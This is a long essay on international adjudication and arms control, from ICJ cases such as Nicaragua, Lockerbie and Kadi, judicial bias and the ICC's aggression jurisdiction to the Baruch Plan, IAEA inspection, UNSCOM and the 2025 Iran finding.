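Clark and Sohn, Ranney and most other planners proposed a court alongside their world police force. The court would judge states, by deciding which of them had attacked another, and the police, by deciding whether the force and the council above it had kept to their own rules. Judging the police is harder, because the accused would be the body that normally carries out the court's judgments. International courts have attempted both since 1945.

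### How a state ends up in court

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, the main court of the United Nations, hears disputes between states. Every member of the United Nations is a party to its statute, but a state has to answer a case only if it has consented. Two governments can agree to submit a particular dispute, and many treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the court. A state can also accept the court's jurisdiction in advance for all legal disputes with other states that have done the same. This option, set out in Article 36 of the statute, is the closest thing the world has to compulsory jurisdiction.

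About 75 of the 193 members have made such a declaration, and most can withdraw it. Australia's declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database (the Verdragenbank), lasts only until Australia gives notice of withdrawal. Some acceptances have already ended, including those of Brazil and Colombia, according to the United Nations list of declarations. States can also exclude the kinds of cases that a court for keeping the peace would exist to hear. India excludes armed conflicts and acts of self-defence, and Germany excludes disputes about sending its forces abroad.

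Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance. After the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament, Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members also agreed to let the court decide. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. China's communist government dropped the acceptance it had inherited from the Nationalists, and the Soviet Union never accepted jurisdiction in advance. In 1987, on Mikhail Gorbachev's initiative, all five began discussing wider compulsory jurisdiction, but according to *Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* they reached no agreement.

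Two lawsuits over one war show how much consent matters. Uganda and Rwanda both sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998, and the Congo sued them both. Uganda had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2005 the court found that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million of the more than $11 billion the Congo wanted. Uganda began to pay. Rwanda had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so in 2006 the court dismissed the case against it without deciding whether its invasion was lawful.

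A victim in the Congo's position can try to sue under a treaty that nearly covers its complaint. Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine sued it under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had falsely accused Ukraine of genocide to justify the war. In March the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting, but Russia kept fighting. Two years later the court decided that the convention did not cover Ukraine's complaint about the invasion, and agreed to consider only whether Ukraine had committed genocide in its eastern provinces.

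### Nicaragua against the United States

The United States accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946. In the early 1980s it was arming and paying the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in early 1984 people working for the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours. After learning that Nicaragua was about to sue, the US government announced on 6 April that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued three days later.

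The court held the United States to its 1946 declaration, which had promised six months' notice of any change. Nicaragua's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction was also doubtful, since it had signed a declaration for the League's court in 1929 but had apparently never finished ratifying it. The judges accepted the declaration by 11 votes to 5. They also found, by 14 votes to 2, a second basis for the case in the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship.

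In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice. It argued that a war still in progress was a political matter for the Security Council, and that a court could not establish the facts about it. It also complained that most of the judges came from countries that did not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. In October it ended its own general acceptance of that jurisdiction.

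Under Article 53 of its statute, the International Court of Justice can decide a case when the accused state does not take part, but it must first be satisfied that the claim is well founded in fact and law. It did so in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, decided on 27 June 1986. An exception in the American declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction kept the judges from applying the United Nations Charter directly. They instead relied on customary law, which in their view contained much the same ban on force.

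The United States said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua. The court therefore had to define an armed attack, because only that gives a state and its allies the right to fight in self-defence. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack if the operation is large enough, but supplying a neighbour's rebels with weapons is not, although it may still be an unlawful use of force. The judges found too little evidence of large Nicaraguan deliveries after early 1981. They also noted that El Salvador did not declare itself the victim of an attack until August 1984, long after the American operation began.

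The court voted 12 to 3 to reject the claim of self-defence and to find that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming the contras. It did not hold the United States responsible for everything the contras had done, because the Americans had not controlled the rebels' operations closely enough. Only the last of the judgment's sixteen decisions, which reminded both countries to settle their disputes peacefully, was unanimous, according to Envío's *World Court Sides with Justice* (1986), published in Managua the following month.

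The dissenters were Shigeru Oda of Japan, Stephen Schwebel of the United States and Robert Jennings of Britain. Schwebel thought that Nicaragua had lied about its arms deliveries to El Salvador and that the court had believed it. Later evidence gives him some support. But the United States, which knew most about those deliveries, had refused to appear, and the court had no investigators of its own. A world court that had to name an aggressor would need investigators so that a state could not escape a finding by withholding its evidence.

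The United States ignored the judgment. Two days before the ruling, the House of Representatives had approved another $100 million for the contras. Article 94 of the Charter obliges a state to comply with judgments in its own cases and lets the winner ask the Security Council for measures if it doesn't. The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting does not apply to this article. On 31 July the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. Eleven members voted in favour, and Britain, France and Thailand abstained. The United States vetoed another resolution in October, and the General Assembly then urged compliance by 94 votes to 3. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which needed American aid, dropped the claim for compensation.

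The judges showed that they would rule against a superpower over a war it was still conducting, and they gave other governments a reasoned account of what it had done wrong. But the court lost the superpower as a future defendant, as it had lost France ten years earlier. Powerful states that can withdraw their consent will probably do so the first time it harms their interests, so a court meant to keep the peace would need jurisdiction that no member could cancel.

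### Lockerbie

A bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988 and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try its own citizens, and in March 1992 it sued both countries under that treaty at the International Court of Justice. It asked the court to immediately order them not to use threats or sanctions.

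The judges finished hearing arguments on 28 March. Three days later, before they had ruled, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply with the demands and imposed an air and arms embargo. Ten members voted for the resolution, including Britain and the United States, the defendants in the lawsuit, and five abstained. If the two defendants had also abstained, as parties to a dispute must when the Council discusses a peaceful settlement, the resolution would have had eight votes, one fewer than the minimum.

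In April the court refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's duties to the United Nations override its duties under other treaties, and the judges thought that, on its face, this applied to the Council's order. Libya appeared to have lost its treaty right because its opponents obtained a Council resolution against it during the case.

In 1998, though, the court decided that it could hear the full case. Libya had sued before the Council issued its order, so the order could not take away jurisdiction that already existed. This left open whether the court could rule that the Council had exceeded its powers. Schwebel, by then the court's president, thought it could not. The Charter gives the court no power to review the Council, and the San Francisco conference had not adopted a Belgian proposal that would have let a state ask for the court's opinion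 when the Council threatened the state's essential rights. Other judges replied that the Charter both grants and limits the Council's powers, and that those limits mean little if only the Council can interpret them.

The court never had to choose, because all three governments agreed in 2003 to end the lawsuit. Libya had surrendered the two men in 1999 to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, which convicted one and acquitted the other.

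Schwebel's side had a practical argument as well as a legal one. If a state could suspend sanctions by suing, every state under sanctions would sue, and the Council could no longer act as quickly as its founders wanted. But Lockerbie was a poor case for trusting the Council's judgment, because two of its members were deciding their own dispute.

### The blacklist

The European Court of Justice, the highest court of the European Union, went further in two judgments about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put him on its list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters, which required all states to freeze his assets. He received no hearing, and nobody showed him any evidence. The European Union copied the list into its own law, and Kadi challenged that law.

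A lower European court dismissed Kadi's case in 2005, saying it could check the Council's order only against the few rules of international law that bind everybody. In September 2008 the higher court disagreed. It left the Council's resolution alone but held that European law must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Council order. Kadi had been unable to defend himself, so the court struck down the European measure against him and gave European governments three months to repair it.

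The European Commission sent him a short summary of the accusations and froze his assets again. He won a second time, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in July 2013. The court said that judges had to check whether the reasons rested on solid facts, and that none of the accusations came with supporting evidence. The Council had already taken him off its list in October 2012.

Meanwhile, pressure from such cases had changed the Council's own procedure. In December 2009 it created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to leave the al-Qaeda list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian lawyer, was the first to hold the post. From 2011, a person the ombudsperson recommended for removal came off the list after 60 days unless every member of the committee objected or one of them took the matter to the full Council. This was a real check on the Council, although the Council could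 abolish it.

### What a judge of the police would need

Kadi won because the Security Council depended on European governments to freeze his money, and a European court could give those governments orders. Judges would have a similar hold on a world force made up of national contingents. A Canadian court, for example, might forbid Canadian soldiers to take part in an unlawful operation. But courts in forty countries could then break up the force, and some of them would be under their governments' control. A standing force needs nobody else to carry out its orders, so judges would have to bind its commanders directly.

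Judges have been more timid when an international force has hurt people. In March 2000 some boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs that NATO had dropped the year before. One boy died and his brother lost his sight. Their father sued France, whose troops led the international force in that area, before the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg. The court rejected the case in 2007, and the family had no other international court to go to. The judges attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the United Nations, which had not signed the European human rights convention, and they did not want to interfere with the Security Council's operations.

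A court for a world police force would therefore need the right to hear complaints about the force from states and from the people it harms, without the force's consent. It would also need to see secret evidence, which the European judges never got in Kadi's case. Above all, it would need to be fast, because troops can act long before a court rules. General MacArthur's troops crossed the 38th parallel within two weeks of getting permission, while Libya waited nearly six years to learn that the International Court of Justice could hear its case, and Kadi spent almost twelve years in litigation.

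A court that can rule quickly creates a danger, because an aggressor would ask it to halt the police on the first day of the war. Giving the judges a narrow question is one way to reduce this risk. If the mandate requires the force to stop at the old border, a judge can look at a map and rule within a day on whether it has crossed. If the mandate is to restore peace in the area, as it was in Korea, the judge has to make decisions that belong to the commander and the politicians. Precise mandates would help courts more than broad powers of review would.

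Armed forces would also have to obey the judges. Neither the Lockerbie case nor the Kadi case tested whether an army would stop because a court told it to. The court could declare that soldiers need not follow unlawful orders, but the generals might still continue if their soldiers kept obeying them.

### Do judges vote for their own side?

The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the fifteen judges of the International Court of Justice to nine-year terms, and no state has a veto. By custom each permanent member almost always had a judge, but Britain lost its seat in 2017 and Russia in 2023. A state that has no judge of its nationality on the bench can appoint a judge ad hoc for its own case. This was meant to make states more willing to appear and to ensure that at least one judge understood their arguments.

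Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested whether the court's judges favour particular states. They took its cases from 1946 to 2004 and recorded whether each judge voted for the state that brought the case (the applicant) or its opponent (the respondent). They checked whether either party was the judge's own state and, if not, which party the judge's country more closely resembled. For example, if the judge's country scores 9 on a ten-point scale of democracy, the applicant 8 and the respondent 2, the judge's country is seven points from the respondent and one from the applicant. The measure is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, and a positive number means that the judge's country is more like the applicant. They calculated the same difference for income per head.

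Judges voted for their own state, or the state that appointed them, about 90% of the time. When their own state was not involved, they favoured countries about as rich as theirs. There was weaker evidence that they favoured countries with a similar political system or culture. Membership of NATO and the Cold War blocs made no significant difference.

Judges have continued to side with their home states since then. In the eighteen cases the court decided on their substance between 2005 and 2016, judges voted for their own state or the state that appointed them 31 times out of 35, while the other judges split almost evenly between the two sides. The four exceptions all came in unanimous rulings. But judges no longer detectably favored states similar to their own in wealth or political system, though a modest effect might not show up in so small a sample.

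Of those 35 judges, 33 were ad hoc, so they may not have been taking orders from home. A government can choose as its ad hoc judge a lawyer who already agrees with its case and may sincerely vote for it. Il Ro Suh found in 1969 that ad hoc judges had supported their governments 91% of the time and permanent judges about 70%, which suggests that selection explains some of the pattern. Both parties also usually have a judge, so the two votes cancel out.

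Hernández (2012), in *Impartiality and Bias at the International Court of Justice*, objects more broadly that the court deliberates in secret, so outsiders cannot distinguish a judge's loyalty to a country from the effects of legal training or a diplomatic career. He cites Rosalyn Higgins, a former president of the court, who said that stereotypes about nationality were far from how the judges argued. He also cites a study by Adam Smith that used the same method and found no national bias. Hernández had worked for the court as a legal officer and law clerk, so he had seen more of it than its critics, but he might also have been more inclined to defend it.

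His objection is strong against claims about motives, but the vote has the same consequences for the losing state whatever the judges' motives were. Later research has also found divisions that Posner and de Figueiredo missed. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on votes from 1946 to 2015, finds that judges vote more like colleagues whose countries share their own country's region or military alliance. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used all the non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place the judges on a scale according to how often they agreed. The main division was between pro-Western and anti-Western judges, and it resembled the division between their governments in the General Assembly.

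Dyevre's method excludes unanimous decisions, so it shows which way judges lean when they disagree but not how often politics matters. The cases that a world police force would bring to court are likely to be divisive. Three judges from allied countries dissented in the Nicaragua case, and the Russian and Chinese judges dissented in Ukraine's, but neither group was large enough to change the result. Judges can also vote against their own countries. Schwebel did so on two points in 1986, over his country's failure to warn ships about the mines and over a manual that encouraged the contras to commit crimes.

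A court that sends armies to war would need stronger safeguards than the present court has. A simple start would be to take the vote away from ad hoc judges, who could still explain their state's case. Requiring a large majority, such as eleven of fifteen judges, would make it hard for one bloc to name the aggressor alone, but it would also let a bloc of five prevent a ruling against a friendly state.

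### Trying leaders for aggression

The International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, tries individuals. It opened in 2002, mainly to deal with genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Since July 2018 it has also been able to try the crime of aggression. The accused must have helped to plan, start or carry out an attack that is a manifest violation of the Charter while in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action, so ordinary soldiers cannot commit this crime.

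The court can try a foreigner for war crimes on a member's territory even if his own country never joined. For aggression, members can opt out of the court's jurisdiction, and it cannot try citizens of a non-member, even if they invade a member, unless the Security Council refers the case. Any permanent member can veto a referral. In March 2023 the court could therefore issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but it could not charge him with the decision to invade. In July 2025 its members considered removing the exemption for aggression but postponed the decision until 2029.

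Ukraine and its supporters have been building a separate tribunal to fill the gap. In June 2025, President Zelensky and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, signed an agreement to create it. On 15 May 2026, 36 states and the European Union approved the committee that will manage it (Bereziuk, 2026, *EU and 36 other countries approve key decision to launch Special Tribunal*). *Это соглашение*, a report by Radio Liberty's Russian service (Радио Свобода), describes three chambers with 15 judges. An independent panel will propose the judges and the committee will confirm them.

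The tribunal has not begun work. Sixteen states must ratify the agreement that sets up its steering committee, and Ukraine became the tenth on 25 November 2026, according to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026). All ten are European. The tribunal cannot try Putin while he is president, because its statute preserves the immunity of a serving president, prime minister and foreign minister. *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) points out that investigators can still build a case against him, which would be ready if he left office.

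The committee that pays for the tribunal and chooses its judges consists of Ukraine and states friendly to it. According to Investor.bg's *36 държави се присъединиха към Специалния трибунал за престъплението агресия срещу Украйна*, only Australia and Costa Rica among the 36 states are outside Europe, and four members of the European Union did not join. Gianluca Esposito, the Council of Europe's director general for human rights, told a United Nations event in October that the tribunal's legitimacy would depend on broad and diverse membership, as Центр журналистских расследований's *Представитель Совета Европы призвал страны ООН присоединяться к Спецтрибуналу по агрессии РФ* (2026) reported. Russia calls the tribunal illegitimate and has warned other countries not to join.

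This looks like the problem Carr saw in Davies's equity tribunal, where the satisfied states would have chosen the judges. The defence is that the main facts are public and that most of the General Assembly deplored the invasion, so even a neutral court would very likely reach the same finding of aggression. Who the judges are matters more for later questions, such as how much a particular general knew and how long his sentence should be.

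### Sanctions on the judges

The United States never joined the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against its staff, citing its warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, and an earlier investigation of American troops in Afghanistan. By August 2026 he had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors and the former chief prosecutor, according to the Associated Press's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). Nerozzi (2026) reports in *US directly sanctions 'rogue' International Criminal Court* that the State Department sanctioned the court itself on 9 October.

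The sanctions freeze any assets in the United States and cut people off from its financial system, which nearly all international banks use. One of the judges is Kimberly Prost, who once heard appeals from people on the Security Council's blacklist. She lost her credit cards, and Amazon's Alexa stopped responding to her. Another is the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, whom Russia had already put on a wanted list in 2023 because she was one of the judges who issued the warrant for Putin.

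Secretary of State Marco Rubio objects that the International Criminal Court prosecutes officials "whose government has not consented to ICC jurisdiction", in a statement quoted by The Standard's *US sanctions ICC president, senior trial lawyer in latest attack on court*. His argument is serious because a treaty normally binds only the states that sign it. The court's supporters reply that a country can already try a foreigner who commits a crime on its soil, and that by joining the court it lets international judges do so when its own courts can't or won't. On that view, the United States is asking for an exemption that an American tourist would not get. Whether or not Rubio is right, the United States does not refute a judge's ruling by freezing her bank account.

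Rubio has also promised to press the court's 125 members to leave. Venezuela and Chad soon announced that they would leave, making five departures in a year. Akane had warned in December 2024, two months before Trump's order, that American sanctions could threaten the court's existence. Three of the judges have sued the Trump administration in an American court.

Planners have mostly worried that states would choose biased judges or refuse to appear, and less that a state would target the judges' bank accounts. A world court would need banks, payment systems and software that no single government could shut off, and its member states would have to promise to protect the judges. However, a government that depends on American banks has a strong reason to break that promise.

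### Selective justice

Everyone the International Criminal Court had convicted of atrocities by the end of 2025 came from Africa, though African governments themselves referred several of the early cases. Nobody has stood trial for the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Middle East Forum's *Why the International Criminal Court Cannot Deliver Neutral Justice* cites research on how judges vote and concludes that the court cannot be a neutral arbiter of political conflicts. Much of that research concerns a different court, where states appoint judges to their own cases, which the criminal court does not allow. But the broader complaint that the court isn't neutral is hard to dismiss, because it has no police and depends on states to make arrests. Mongolia, a member of the court, received Putin with a guard of honour in September 2024 instead of arresting him.

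The usual reply is that partial justice is better than none. A murderer has no right to go free because another escaped, and the victims of the one on trial get some justice. This is a good answer to the accused, but a weaker one to everyone who lives under the system. If the police arrest burglars from only one side of town, those arrested may all be guilty, but people on the other side learn that they can steal without being arrested.

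Selective enforcement would do more harm in a world police force than in a court. A court that can reach only weak states leaves strong states roughly as powerful as before, but a force that disarms only weak states makes strong states relatively more powerful, as Roosevelt's plan for four policemen would have done. So the reply is a better defence of selective trials than of selective disarmament, unless the force also protects the states it disarms.

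Trials can prolong a war, since a leader who expects prison may keep fighting. A draft American peace plan for Ukraine in late 2025 included a general amnesty. If giving up the prosecutions ended the war, it might save more lives than any verdict could. But the next leader who considers an invasion would know that he could bargain for an amnesty, and that he would get better terms the longer he kept fighting.

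## The Baruch Plan and the inspection of dangerous technology

A court or a police force usually acts after a state has attacked its neighbour, or at least gathered an army. The atomic bomb made that seem much too late, since one aircraft could destroy a city and nobody knew of a defence. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to police a technology rather than an army.

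This kind of policing needs fewer soldiers but intrudes more on a country. Davies wanted states to hand over their bombers, which anyone can recognise as weapons. But a plant that makes fuel for a power station can look almost the same as one that makes material for bombs, so the police have to go inside and understand what they see.

### An authority that would own the dangerous parts

The American State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, to prepare for the negotiations. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. After seven weeks they produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

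Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by trying to design a system of inspection but unanimously gave up on it, as they explain in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. If states could run any atomic plant they liked and only promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each plant's operators intended. A single separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of scientists and probably students. Few good scientists would want a job looking for bad faith. The inspectors would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and would be unlikely to find a factory that worked in a way they did not know was possible.

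Events in Iraq later gave them some support. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors but did not notice the enrichment.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. This looked feasible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. States and companies could operate research reactors and, later, power stations under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed would be unsuitable for bombs.

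Under the Baruch Plan, a state that opened its own uranium mine would be in breach, whatever it meant to do with the uranium. Inspectors would not have to judge its intentions, just as airport guards searching for guns don't need to know why a passenger is carrying one. The League to Enforce Peace had wanted a similarly simple test in 1915.

The Authority's guards would have been little more than a token force, unable to keep a host country from seizing a plant. Barnard and colleagues relied instead on spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs, and all of them would still need time to build bombs. The plan would therefore have given countries warning but not protection, and it would have helped most those that had a plant to seize. A small state without one would have had to hope that a larger state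 would protect it.

The danger of domination was greater than the token guards suggest. The Authority would have controlled a new source of electricity and helped decide which activities were dangerous enough for it to take over. The consultants knew this and wanted to leave as much as possible to states and private firms. They also suggested that the Authority should have to persuade an international court before entering a suspected site to which it had no right of access, although the court could only have asked the government to let the inspectors in.

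Denaturing does not make nuclear fuel useless for weapons, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which looks to this history for lessons about AI. The licensed reactors would therefore have been riskier than the consultants assumed. The Authority would eventually have had to take over more of the industry or rely on the sort of inspection it was meant to replace.

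### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote parts of it. His version would have left more mining and refining to private companies and let the Authority manage some dangerous plants without owning them.

His most important addition was punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences:

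1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating material suitable for one
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
4. deliberately interfering with the Authority's work
5. running a dangerous project without its licence

The treaty would fix the penalties in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Baruch also mentioned punishing individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be little time for debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

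According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause unrealistic. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the clause made no practical difference. If a state broke the treaty and built bombs, the others could fight it without asking the Council, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help.

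They were probably right about great powers, since punishing one would have meant a world war. The clause mattered more for smaller states, which a friend on the Council could otherwise have shielded with a veto. But because the United States could usually count on a majority there, punishment by majority vote would have looked to the Soviet Union much like letting the United States decide whom to punish.

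### Who would disarm first

Barnard and colleagues thought the Authority had to begin with the world's raw materials, which meant a geological survey that included the Soviet Union. Control of the mines and plants would follow in stages. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls and punishments were working. Barnard and colleagues had left the date open, but they assured their government that it would be in "a favorable position" if the scheme collapsed halfway. The State Department published this assurance, so Soviet officials could read it.

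Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | Negotiators set the date | They go once controls work | They go within three months |
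| Punishment | Other states decide how to respond | The treaty fixes it, with no veto | Each state's own laws set penalties, and the Council keeps its veto |

Wallace objected that, under the American sequence of steps, the Soviet Union would give up its only two bargaining chips at the start. These were the secrecy of its scientific progress and the secrecy of its uranium supply. It would have revealed much of this information while the United States kept its bombs and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then stopped the process with little to lose.

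The American government also had a serious reason for wanting inspection before disarmament. It was sending its army home, while large Soviet forces remained in Europe. Under Gromyko's plan, it would have destroyed its atomic bombs, its main counterweight to those forces, before any inspector could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Neither government could go first without trusting the other, and by then they had very little trust in each other.

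Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946. Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, describes a vote of ten to none in the Atomic Energy Commission on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko still objected to losing the veto over sanctions, but he agreed that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority vote. The proposal then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although the debate continued into 1948.

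### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) attributes this conclusion to Boudreaux and colleagues. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly in October 1946.

The other explanation is that Stalin would never have accepted inspection, but cables from his personal archive make the simplest version of this hard to defend. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway writes that Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned in October 1946 that his side looked weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international control with special inspection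 bodies. Stalin agreed two days later and remarked that control of atomic energy should be permanent. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular international inspection of atomic plants that would stay in national hands.

Approving a cable is much easier than letting foreigners into a secret laboratory. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and Holloway doubts that he or Molotov thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

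Gromyko's recollection combines the two explanations. If he was right, Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons, and the order of steps in Baruch's plan gave him good reason to expect this. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. They conclude that the plan would have failed even without some of these causes.

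A fairer plan would probably have failed too, because Stalin would still have had to stop his bomb programme while the United States, the only country with bombs, promised to scrap them later. But there is little evidence of his private intentions, and nobody tested them by offering to freeze American production during the survey. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify another obstacle that better drafting might not have removed. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed a great deal to it about Soviet defences and industry. For example, a geologist mapping a uranium mine for an international authority would learn where to bomb it, even if he did his job honestly.

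### An agency that can only report

Governments founded a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 1957. It resembles the Soviet proposal of 1947 more than either American plan, since states keep their own plants, which inspectors visit. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency cannot punish anybody. Its board of 35 states can report a breach to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Most states have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty exempts five nuclear powers, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council.

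The consultants of 1946 seem to have been too pessimistic in considering this kind of system hopeless. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Alliances, the cost of the weapons, and American and Soviet pressure explain much of that, but inspection has made it harder to cheat in a declared plant. Secret plants are a bigger problem. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's hidden programme in 2002.

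The agency has no soldiers, but its inspectors can still serve a powerful state. They learn things that state's generals want to know, and their findings can give it a reason to attack.

### American spies and the inspectors in Iraq

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy the weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme. The inspectors did much of this well. They supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and uncovered a biological programme that Iraq had denied.

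The UN Special Commission in Iraq depended heavily on governments, which lent it most of its experts. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane. Iraqi officials often moved documents and equipment just before an inspection, and from the mid-1990s the commission tried to catch them by intercepting their radio messages, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence. Some of the units it listened to both hid weapons material and protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings of their conversations could help someone kill or overthrow him as well as help inspectors find documents.

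The United States went further without telling the commission. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence had hidden its own listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras, and had used it for about three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. American officials had said publicly that their intelligence work was meant to help the inspectors. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led the commission until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had pressed it for information unrelated to its mandate, such as where Saddam was staying.

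In December 1998 Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without a new vote in the Council. Their targets included the headquarters and barracks of security units that the inspectors had studied. The public does not know how much of the targeting relied on information from the inspections, because the two governments had other sources.

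Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies. The complaint was partly true, but it also served Iraq, which had lied repeatedly about its weapons. UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Council replaced it with a commission whose staff worked for the United Nations instead of being on loan from governments. Planners of international armed forces had faced the same choice between national contingents and a standing force, and for inspectors the Council managed to choose a standing body.

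The new inspectors still depended on governments for satellite pictures and tips. They entered Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, while the atomic agency found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors' leader, Hans Blix, said Iraq had not accounted for everything and asked for a few more months. These findings did not prevent the United States and Britain from invading in March 2003, although Butler's critical report had helped justify an attack four years earlier. The two countries' own searchers found no stockpiles either.

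### The finding against Iran

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept intensive inspection in return for relief from sanctions. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States left the agreement in 2018 while the agency was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits. The agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

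The sequence that June was very short:

- On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It was the first such finding in nearly twenty years.
- Early on 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and missile forces and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists.
- On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites.
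- A ceasefire began on 24 June.

Israel had spent months preparing its attack, so the finding almost certainly did not cause it. Prime Minister Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. President Trump's sixty-day deadline for a new nuclear agreement also ran out on 12 June. The board voted at a regular quarterly meeting, and no public evidence shows that it coordinated the date with Israel. However, the United States had helped draft the resolution, and Trump later said he had known about the attack beforehand. This does not prove that the United States timed the vote to help Israel.

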